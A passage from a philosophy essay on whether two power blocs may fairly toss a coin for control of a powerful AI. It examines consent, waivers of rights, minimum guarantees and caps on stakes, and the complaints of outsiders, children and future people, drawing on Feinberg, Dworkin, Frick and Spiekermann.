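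The anti-paternalist can point out that people often make irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney or having a child, and value being able to make them. Mill could answer that neither choice gives up nearly every later choice at once. The draw poses a harder problem for him because, unlike a slavery contract, it gives B an even chance of ending up with far more freedom than before. In version two, B would probably lose its freedom without the draw. Since Mill cares about how much freedom B will have later, he should let B agree to the draw.

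The legal philosopher John Finnis rejects slavery contracts for a different reason. He appeals to equality and dignity, and holds that people have no right to sell themselves into slavery, even to escape crushing burdens. This objection doesn't assume that B has misjudged its own interests, so the anti-paternalist reply doesn't answer it. The objection is to the position A would hold over B, so A would be just as wrong to rule B as a master after winning a race as after winning the toss. Finnis's reasons therefore limit what A may do with its victory, but they give B little reason to prefer the race to the toss.

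### Waiving a right and giving it up for good

Joel Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from relinquishing it. Someone who gives away all his money and lives by begging has declined to use his right to property, but he still has it and can become rich again. If he had relinquished the right itself, he could never own anything again, whatever he earned.

Feinberg gave a similar pair of cases about liberty. A man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for people to bring food and collect rubbish at nine each morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours, but then he can leave. Another man sells himself as a permanent slave in return for a million dollars, paid in advance to his favourite cause. He can't get his liberty back unless his master agrees.

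A waiver can be irrevocable for a limited time without being permanent. Feinberg imagined a spring rite in which men volunteer to hunt and kill each other in a forest for an hour. Nobody can withdraw during the hour, but afterwards every survivor regains his full right to life. Feinberg thought a state could ban the rite, partly because social pressure would make the volunteers' consent doubtful. He thought the American founders believed that people may waive their natural rights, including the right to life, but not relinquish them.

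The draw could take either form. If A directs the shared AI for ten years, B's position resembles that of the man in the locked room. If B also promises never to hold a share again or build a system of its own, it gives up the right itself. That promise may hurt B more than losing the toss, because a bloc with 1 unit and permission to build has some chance of recovering.

A time limit may be worth little in practice, though. Feinberg noticed that nobody can give up their life for a while and then resume it, as they can with money or liberty. Control of a very powerful AI may be like life in this respect. A would have ten years to make sure its term never ended, or to use up the resources B was waiting for. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years, as a precedent for deals that the parties renegotiate in stages. But it warns that the new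 terms will reflect whether one side is stronger by then, and after a draw that side would be A.

A strict anti-paternalist holds that people can give up any right, provided the choice is informed, considered and free. Richard Arneson observes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that personal sovereignty, as Feinberg conceived it, includes the power to waive or transfer almost all of one's autonomy rights. Feinberg thought a state could accept this principle and still refuse every slavery contract, because sane and informed people so rarely want to be slaves that a court might never have good enough evidence that one did.

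A similar presumption would protect a logarithmic bloc in version one, which would give up a safe 4,000 units for a gamble worth 100 to it. In version two, the presumption has no basis, because any sensible bloc would take the better odds. A linear bloc in version one is a harder case, because its choice is rational but a court could reasonably demand strong evidence that its values are so unusual.

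### A minimum for reckless gamblers

Even if B's agreement is valid, justice may require someone to help it after a total loss. Fleurbaey gives the example of a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, is in a coma and may die if he can't afford an expensive operation. Fleurbaey suggests two reasons for helping him. One is that he has fallen below the threshold of a decent life, which a society might guarantee to everyone whatever their past choices. The other is that he was unlucky, since even minimal luck would have kept him from harm.

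The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dworkin's followers would call such help charity and think it unfair to make others pay for it. If the help is charity, other people may choose whether to give it and how much, but if justice requires it, the rider has a claim to it and a state may tax others to pay for it.

The objection about unfair burdens is weaker when B asks A for a minimum. The people who would pay for the motorcyclist include careful riders who never ran his risk, whereas A ran the same risk as B and can provide the minimum from what it won. A could still object that the agreement promised it the whole prize. Vallentyne's rule about advance notice suggests that this objection would be good only if nobody had told A beforehand that the loser was entitled to a minimum.

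The minimum could also be very small compared with the prize. If each bloc has 10 units today, guaranteeing the loser 10 would leave it as rich as it is now and take about a thousandth of the winner's prize. But B could have enough to live on and still have no say in anything the AI does. To object to that powerlessness, B would need an argument other than a threshold for decent living, such as Finnis's.

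Fleurbaey also argues that we should judge gambles by their results. He imagines an observer who knows how every gamble will turn out. She would regard the loser's decision to toss as a mistake made in ignorance, unless the loser enjoyed the risk so much that it had no regrets. Before the toss, we know that one bloc will have 10,000 units and the other 1, though not which. He thinks the observer would need only that knowledge to judge the distribution, so we can already judge it as she would. An anti-paternalist can reply that the observer could have warned the loser, while we can only stop both blocs from taking a chance that each wants. In version two, stopping them would also lead to the race, whose results might be worse.

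Fleurbaey doesn't conclude that every loser should get full compensation. One standard he considers, Conditional Equality, assesses people by how they would have fared with the attitudes of the most cautious members of society. Under this standard, a linear bloc that lost the toss in version one would get nothing above the minimum, because a cautious bloc in its place would have kept 4,000 units. In version two, a cautious bloc would have signed and lost too, so B would have a claim to more.

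### What limits on the stakes do

Forethought would rather limit losses in advance. For early deals, it suggests options including a floor on what anyone can lose, a cap on how much anyone may own and a cap on how much anyone may stake. The cap on stakes could be, for instance, 10 per cent of a party's eventual claim on future resources. Between two blocs, a rule that nobody may own more than 9,000 of 10,000 units has the same effect as a floor of 1,000 if the loser gets the rest.

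For a logarithmic bloc, the certainty equivalent of a fair toss is the square root of the winner's amount multiplied by the loser's. If the winner must leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the toss is worth

$$\sqrt{9{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = 3{,}000,$$

compared with 100 when the loser keeps 1 unit. Suppose instead that each bloc already holds 5,000 units and may stake only a tenth of them. The winner then ends with 5,500 and the loser with 4,500, and the toss is worth

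$$\sqrt{5{,}500 \times 4{,}500} \approx 4{,}975.$$

| Terms of the toss | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Worth to a linear bloc | Worth to a square-root bloc | Worth to a logarithmic bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 1 | about 5,000 | about 2,550 | 100 |
| Floor of 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 5,000 | about 2,658 | about 316 |
| Floor of 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 5,000 | about 2,997 | about 995 |
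| Floor of 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Stakes capped at a tenth of 5,000 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | about 4,987 | about 4,975 |

The first few units make the most difference to a logarithmic bloc. A floor of 100 takes 1 per cent of the winner's prize and makes the toss about ten times as valuable to such a bloc. A linear bloc expects about 5,000 units under any of these terms, so it has no reason to resist a floor. Even a compulsory floor would therefore frustrate only a party that preferred the larger gamble, which leaves the anti-paternalist little to object to.

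The floor of 1,000 still doesn't make the toss attractive to cautious blocs in version one. A logarithmic bloc would rather keep its safe 4,000 units, and a square-root bloc would be indifferent. The floor helps far more in version two, where the logarithmic bloc values the race at about 63 units. But A would have to honour the floor after taking control of the AI. The blocs could reduce the risk that it wouldn't by setting aside 1,000 units for each side before the toss, if they could find a form of wealth the winner couldn't seize.

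A cap on stakes requires more, because each bloc has to be able to keep the nine-tenths it doesn't stake. The two must therefore already have a way to divide control and enforce the division. In version two they have none, so a strict cap would forbid the toss and leave them to race.

In version one the blocs can divide control, but each then holds 4,000 units. If they toss for a tenth of each share, one bloc ends up with 4,400 and the other with 3,600. A logarithmic bloc values this toss at about 3,980 units, so if it signs by mistake it loses the equivalent of 20 units instead of 3,900. Two linear blocs would lose nearly all the benefit of tossing, because their gain of about 1,000 units each came from putting everything under one controller.

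A cap of a tenth would leave Dai's paperclip and staple AIs both with too little, since each needs at least 60 per cent of the universe and even the winner would end with 55. A floor of 10 per cent would leave the winner enough, but the remaining tenth would be worthless to the loser. Forethought accepts that none of its safeguards is completely reliable and that they could block deals that ought to happen.

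### A blend instead of a draw

B might also object that nobody needed to hold a draw, because the designers could have built one model that served both blocs. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a result in August 2026 that seems to support this. They assume that a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and that each person's utility from a choice is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features, such as its cost or whom it helps. A model's impact is a list of numbers recording how far its choices promote each feature, on average, over the questions it will face. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

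In a random dictatorship, someone draws one person by lot and builds the model that this person would most like. If person $n$ has probability $\lambda_n$ of being drawn and would choose impact $\psi_n$, the average impact is

$$\bar\psi = \sum_n \lambda_n \psi_n.$$

Because welfare is a weighted sum, each person's expected welfare depends only on this average. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that any average of achievable impacts is itself achievable, at least as a limit. A single blended model can therefore have the impact $\bar\psi$ and give everyone the same expected welfare as the draw, unless $\bar\psi$ is at the edge of what is possible. In that case, a single model can get arbitrarily close to $\bar\psi$ but never reach it. This can happen when everyone agrees about one kind of choice, because any dictator would make that choice the same way every time, while the blended model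 always keeps a little randomness.

The blended model compromises through that randomness. Suppose blocs A and B disagree about 1,000 equally important decisions. On average, each bloc would get its way in 500 of them, whether they held a draw or used a blended model that sided with each bloc half the time. But after a draw, one bloc gets its way in all 1,000 and the other in none, while under the blended model each bloc has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting its way in between 450 and 550.

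If the blocs care only about that expected number, B can't say that the draw gave it worse prospects, but it can say that A could have avoided creating a loser without lowering that number for either bloc. But both blocs were indifferent when they signed, so neither had a reason to propose the blend. The objection should matter more to a mediator. If two schemes are equally good for both blocs beforehand, and only one is certain to leave a bloc with nothing, Cohen's worry about unfair results is a good reason to choose the other.

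A cautious bloc has a stronger complaint because it would have preferred the blend, but then the draw and the blend are no longer equivalent. If the blend reliably gave each bloc 5,000 units, a bloc with logarithmic utility would value it fifty times as highly as the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues can allow for utility that isn't linear in an option's raw attributes by adding more features. Their measure of welfare still averages over separate decisions, so it doesn't cover a bloc that values the first ten decisions that go its way far more than the last ten. Such a bloc should base its complaint on its aversion to risk, which the theorem leaves out.

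In other cases, the linear assumption fails in a way that favours the draw. An even blend would give Dai's two AIs half the universe each, which neither wants. Some decisions are worth making only as a set, so an AI that sided with A one day and B the next might leave them with two half-built power stations. And if the AI has a single enormous decision to make, a blended model can give each bloc an equal chance of getting its way only by choosing at random, as the draw does.

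Matching the draw is also a low standard for a compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, since the draw will usually pick someone from the majority. The equivalent blend gives each person the same welfare as the draw, so it has the same fault. In their data on 2,387 people's preferences between AI answers, some people did worse under it than if the model had answered at random.

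Designers could instead maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person at least what the draw would give them in expectation. Two blocs that cared about different decisions might both gain, because each could give way where it cared less. B would then have a better complaint, that A had passed over an arrangement that improved both blocs' prospects. But the blocs might lie about what they want. Nobody can gain by lying in a random dictatorship, but the researchers don't guarantee this for the alternative.

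The winner of the toss also has more power than the dictator in the theorem, who only decides how a model answers a given range of questions. A bloc that directs the AI can choose what to ask it and can retrain it. So a blended model would protect B only if somebody could stop A from retraining it later. If nobody could, the blend was never really available, and B can't complain that A chose the draw instead.

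## People who never agreed

Only the person who has a complaint can waive it. B's agreement may settle a great deal between B and A, but it can't waive C's complaint, just as you can't cancel a debt that somebody owes your neighbour. For C, the toss is brute luck whoever wins, because C neither took a gamble nor had the chance to decline one. If A wins and treats C kindly, that is good brute luck. If the blocs had offered C a place in the draw on fair terms and C had turned it down, some of what followed would reflect C's own choice, as it does when someone declines affordable insurance.

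### Outsiders, dissenters, children and people not yet born

An absent party is anyone who is bound by the result but did not agree to the draw. This includes people in the two blocs as well as in C.

The people of C have no connection with those who signed, and nobody in the negotiations claimed to speak for them. But a citizen of B who opposed the draw had a government that spoke for her, and she may have had a vote in choosing it, so part of her complaint is against her own leaders.

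Children can't yet consent to anything so serious. Adults regularly decide for them, but are supposed to do so as guardians. A parent may agree to an operation the child needs, but may not bet the child's inheritance for fun.

People not yet born raise a further difficulty, because the toss will affect which of them ever exist. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, relies on the familiar point that if a couple had conceived on another day, a different sperm would almost certainly have been involved, and the child would have been somebody else. Control of a powerful AI would influence where people live and whom they meet, and so nearly every later conception. A woman born thirty years after A's victory would probably never have existed if B had won. She therefore can't say that A's victory left her worse off, but she can still complain that she doesn't have enough to live on, or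 that nobody should have such power over her, since neither complaint requires a comparison with another life.

### What a representative may stake

Governments sign treaties that bind citizens who voted against them, and they could hardly deal with each other otherwise. But permission to manage people's affairs doesn't include the right to stake all of them at once. For example, a pension manager who is free to choose investments may not bet the whole fund on a coin toss, even at favourable odds.

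One reason is that the leaders may not share their members' attitude to risk. Suppose B's leaders have linear values and its members have logarithmic ones. In version one, leaders judging by their own values would give up a safe 4,000 units for a draw that is worth only 100 to the members. In version two, the toss is better than the race however cautious the members are, so the leaders have a much better case for signing without a special mandate.

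If B held a referendum and 60 per cent voted for the draw, the other 40 per cent would still not have agreed to it. But people often accept that a majority may bind them, partly because they may win the next vote and partly because constitutions protect some rights from any vote. A lost draw might leave nothing important to vote on, which is a reason to require much more than a bare majority and not to stake the members' basic liberties at all. If a government's authority comes from its members, it also can't exceed theirs, so a member who could not validly sell herself into slavery can't have authorised her leaders to do it for her.

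### The passenger who was asleep

A government might reply that its citizens have agreed tacitly, by staying in the country and accepting its benefits. Pomona College's lecture notes include David Hume's answer from *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume doubted that a poor peasant freely chooses to stay in a country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He compared this to saying that a man accepts a ship's captain as his master by remaining on board, even though others carried him there asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

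A citizen of B who dislikes the draw is worse off than Hume's peasant, because emigrating wouldn't free her from the result. Even if she learns a language and moves to A or C, the winner of the toss will still control the AI that shapes her life there.

Contract lawyers have had a similar argument. Barnett, in *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract* (1992), defends the idea that people who sign an enforceable contract also consent to a court's rules for matters the contract leaves out. Jules Coleman objected that this would make people consent to any rule a court applied, however obnoxious, and that people hardly ever get to choose between legal systems. Both objections also apply to citizens. If living in B meant consenting to whatever B's government decides, it would mean consenting even to the loss of everything.

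Barnett replies that silence can still count as consent to a rule when people can easily find out what the rule is and contract out of it. This makes sense for a sales contract. Someone in C can find out about the toss by reading the news, but she has no way to opt out of its result.

It would also be hard to infer consent from the public's dealings with AI so far. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a few people typically make the most important design choices. Members of the public help to produce training data when they write reviews or solve the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, often without realising that they are contributing anything of value. Some organisations have begun to consult the public through "alignment assemblies", in which people deliberate about how AI should behave. But Bachmann and colleagues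 think the question of whether to build a given system at all comes first. Someone who has helped to decide how a chatbot should behave has not agreed to let two powers toss a coin for control of a far more powerful AI.

A captain may still act without the passengers' consent when he changes course in a storm to save the ship, and a passenger who came aboard asleep has no good reason to object. The danger to everyone on board justifies the change, even though that passenger never agreed to it. A and B might therefore look for a justification that doesn't depend on C's agreement.

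### What C would have agreed to

They might say that C would have agreed if anyone had asked. This is hypothetical consent, and Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) gave the classic objection to relying on it. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is not a pale form of an actual contract; "it is no contract at all". He was criticising Rawls's use of an imaginary agreement to support principles of justice.

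Ronald Dworkin imagined two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player could say that the second would have agreed to this if they had discussed it beforehand, but his real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. If the second player can answer that argument, the hypothetical agreement adds no further argument against him.

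In another of Dworkin's examples, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. C might likewise have been willing to sell its claim to any future resources for very little before anyone understood what AI could do, but that would not entitle A to take the claim at the old price afterwards.

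Dworkin allowed an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, since he loses nothing by not being asked. A and B could use this reasoning if a race were going to begin within the hour and nobody could reach C in time. But they negotiated for months and could have consulted C during that time.

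Coleman explained that if the only evidence people would have agreed to a rule is that it would have served their interests, then the justification rests entirely on those interests, and appealing to hypothetical consent adds little. Craswell, in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings* (1992), accepts this and points out a further problem when people differ. Suppose one rule suits 80 per cent of contracting pairs and another suits the other 20 per cent. A court that has to choose a single rule may have good reason to choose the first, but it can't truthfully call it the rule the parties would have agreed to.

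A rule sometimes works by excluding people who would have objected to it. In Craswell's example, some plots of land are likely to erode, and only the sellers know which. If sellers have to pay for erosion damage, buyers will avoid the bad plots and the total gains will rise. The owners of those plots would never have agreed to this rule, because it leaves them with no buyers. We can say that everyone would have agreed only if we decide not to count these owners. People in C may also disagree with one another. If both blocs would persecute a minority in C, A and B can claim that everyone would have accepted the toss only by leaving that minority out.

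### Discounting a complaint by its chance

Perhaps A and B should argue directly that the toss improved C's prospects, instead of imagining that C agreed to it. Some contractualists, who share Scanlon's idea that an arrangement must be justifiable to each person it affects, think this can be enough.

Johann Frick developed this position in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, independently of what happens to the others. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's expected score is 9.99 with the risky vaccine and 8 with the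 safe one.

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, and don't add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. On Frick's ex ante version, the strength of a complaint depends on how likely the harm is. Each child's complaint against the risky vaccine is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than the complaint against a paralysed leg. Doctors should therefore use the risky vaccine, and they can tell every family that it was the best choice for their child.

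But about 1,000 children will die, and the chance that none will is practically zero. Ex post contractualists say that when we know somebody will be harmed, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if we can't yet name the person. So they would choose the safe vaccine.

Rüger presses the objection with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants would survive with disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he kills them all. A contractualist who can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box will save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box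 and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view now favours letting the hostage in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should matter, and I find that hard to answer.

The ex post view also has a serious problem, because it seems to prohibit much of ordinary life. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses people who live under flight paths and never fly. Ten million of them each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten will be injured. If the complaints of those ten count in full, and nobody may add up the benefits to passengers, flying seems to be wrong.

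Endörfer's main concern is what happens after someone is harmed. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to a piece of an aeroplane. Endörfer thinks ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb should be compensated for the arm, and not merely for the tiny risk of losing it. Suppose proper compensation for an arm is $1 million, and the value of the risk is therefore $1 a person. Paying everyone a dollar in advance would cost $10 million, the same as paying ten victims $1 million each. It would be callous to choose the first scheme and tell Jeb that he had already received his dollar.

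C is more like Jeb than like the vaccinated children. Each child takes a risk to get a benefit, whereas A and B get the chance to control the AI and C gets only the consequences. C's risk is also far greater than Jeb's. If one of the two blocs would ruin C, discounting C's complaint by the chance of that result only halves it. A bad result would also affect everyone in C at once, leaving no lucky neighbours to help the unlucky ones.

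### Whether the draw leaves anyone else worse off

Forethought's basic case for early deals includes the premise that nobody else is hurt. Whether the toss hurts anyone else depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose C would have 100 units if A won, 1 unit if B won or a war ruined everyone, and 100 units under a safe division, because the two blocs would compete for its trade.

| What A and B do | C's chance of 100 units | C's average |
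|---|---|---|
| Divide control safely (version one) | 100% | 100 |
| Toss the coin | 50% | 50.5 |
| Race (version two) | 45% | about 45.6 |

In version one, the toss makes C's prospects much worse, so the premise is false. Two linear blocs would gain about 1,000 units each on average by exposing C to a 50% chance of ruin. In version two, the toss improves C's prospects, however cautious C is, so the premise is true of C's prospects. But C may still end up with almost nothing.

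Even in version two, C can question the comparison, because A and B would be the ones racing. Two drivers who threaten to race through a village can't expect the villagers to thank them for tossing a coin instead. Each bloc may have a good excuse for not stopping alone, if it couldn't trust the other to stop. But C can ask what A and B did together to make stopping possible, and if they did very little, the danger of a race is a poor defence.

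C may also dispute that the prize belonged to A and B. Forethought imagines the United States claiming some of the stars and giving every American citizen an equal, tradeable share in them. Given that distribution, a deal between two citizens about their shares might hurt nobody else. But people in other countries would have no shares, and they could reasonably object to the distribution itself. The 10,000 units in the toss are mostly future resources that nobody has used yet, so C could lose out even if the blocs take nothing C now holds.

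Some deals do help outsiders. Forethought points out that if one person makes a deal to get more resources for a moral cause, everybody else who cares about that cause benefits too. A toss could likewise help C's people if they shared the winner's aims, but they may want different things. Suppose C's northern half would do well under A and badly under B, and its southern half the reverse. Every individual has an even chance, but one half is certain to lose. An ex post contractualist would give that half's complaint full weight before the toss. In version two, though, the race is also certain to leave at least one half badly off, and it might ruin both. So even this stricter view gives C little reason to prefer the race. It is mainly an objection to choosing the toss when a safe division is available.

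### Telling the loser "you could easily have won"

Spiekermann doesn't think fair odds are enough. He asks what we can truthfully tell a loser afterwards, especially one who never agreed to the lottery. A good reason for accepting the result is that the loser could easily have won.

He compares several ways of giving one indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. An ordinary coin toss works well because the slightest change in the throw would have reversed the result. Suppose the organiser instead uses the random numbers that a Dutch university lottery gave the two people decades ago, when it decided where each would study. Those numbers were just as random as a coin toss. But if the loser had drawn the winning number, he would have gone to a different city, made different friends and become a rather different person. So "you could easily have won" is a much weaker thing to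 tell him.

Spiekermann sets four tests for a lottery.

- The same person must have been able to win.
- A reversed result must have been close at hand.
- The person who would have won must be psychologically similar to the person who actually lost.
- The lottery must not be designed so that one possible loser gets a better reason than the other.

The toss between A and B does well on all four, at least if we can treat a bloc like a person. B was ready to take control, and a slightly different throw would have given control to B as it was that morning. A can therefore offer a reason for the result in addition to B's consent.

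C fails the first test because C had no chance of winning. Either A or B would have won however the coin landed. C's lack of consent isn't the problem, since Spiekermann's reason is meant for people who had no opportunity to consent.

A could offer the weaker reason that C could easily have had a kinder ruler. Similarly, Spiekermann would tell the victims of a vaccine whose failures are truly random that they could easily have been among those it saved. A's claim is true of the northern half of C if B wins, and of the southern half if A wins. But it is not true of a minority that both blocs would persecute. They are like children whose genes make a vaccine certain to fail. Spiekermann, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Broome, says that a good result was "never on the cards" for such children.

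Frick thinks that such children have no special complaint if nobody could identify them in advance, since the odds looked the same for everybody. Spiekermann disagrees, because the children never had a real chance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* takes a related view, on which objective risk can weaken a complaint but mere ignorance of who will lose can't. On either view, A and B should find out before they toss whom both of them would harm, and not having looked would not excuse them.

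### A ticket, a veto or a guarantee

The blocs could give C a ticket of its own. An equal three-way draw would fail in both versions, because each bloc would have only a one-in-three chance of winning. In version one, a linear bloc would give up its safe 4,000 units only for at least about a 40 per cent chance of winning, so two such blocs could concede at most about 20 per cent to C. In version two, each bloc has a 45 per cent chance of winning the race and won't accept less in a draw, so C could have at most 10 per cent, which equals the chance of a ruinous war that the draw removes.

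These figures show what A and B would concede. They are so low only because C can't race, so they are no guide to what C is owed. Still, A could truthfully say that C could have won if it had a ticket. The ticket wouldn't answer C's complaint that it was entered without its agreement. And if C won, it would rule A and B, which wouldn't help people in C who think nobody should have that much power.

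A veto would address the complaint about entry, because the draw could go ahead only with C's agreement. But if every individual had one, there would almost never be a draw. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, a thousand people would all agree about 37 per cent of the time, and ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts. A single person could also hold out for a better deal. C could give its veto to an elected council, but C's own dissenters and children would then depend on representatives, just as B's do. In version two, using the veto would lead to the race, so C's agreement would be no freer than B's.

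A guaranteed minimum gives C something whoever wins, and it doesn't require C's agreement. The minimum could be large. In version two, the winner could give C nearly 1,000 of its 10,000 units before a linear bloc would rather race. The limit is about 1,880 units for a square-root bloc and about 6,020 for a logarithmic bloc, because such a bloc gains much more from a slightly better chance of winning than it loses from a smaller prize. Endörfer defends a similar requirement, taken from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee in advance to compensate the victims enough to reduce their harm to a reasonable level.

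| What C receives | Complaint it answers | What C can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket | Losing, since C could have won | Being entered without its agreement, and the size of the stakes |
| A veto that C can safely use | Being entered in the draw | A crooked toss, or abuse by the winner |
| A guaranteed minimum | The stakes, at least in part | Being entered, and having no say afterwards |

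The guarantee is the only one of these that children and people not yet born can benefit from without somebody else choosing for them. If A and B have time for just one, they should choose the guarantee, and set the resources aside before the toss so that C doesn't have to rely on the winner's goodwill. They should also write down what the winner may not do to C's people, because a thousand units would be worth very little to a population that A was free to imprison.
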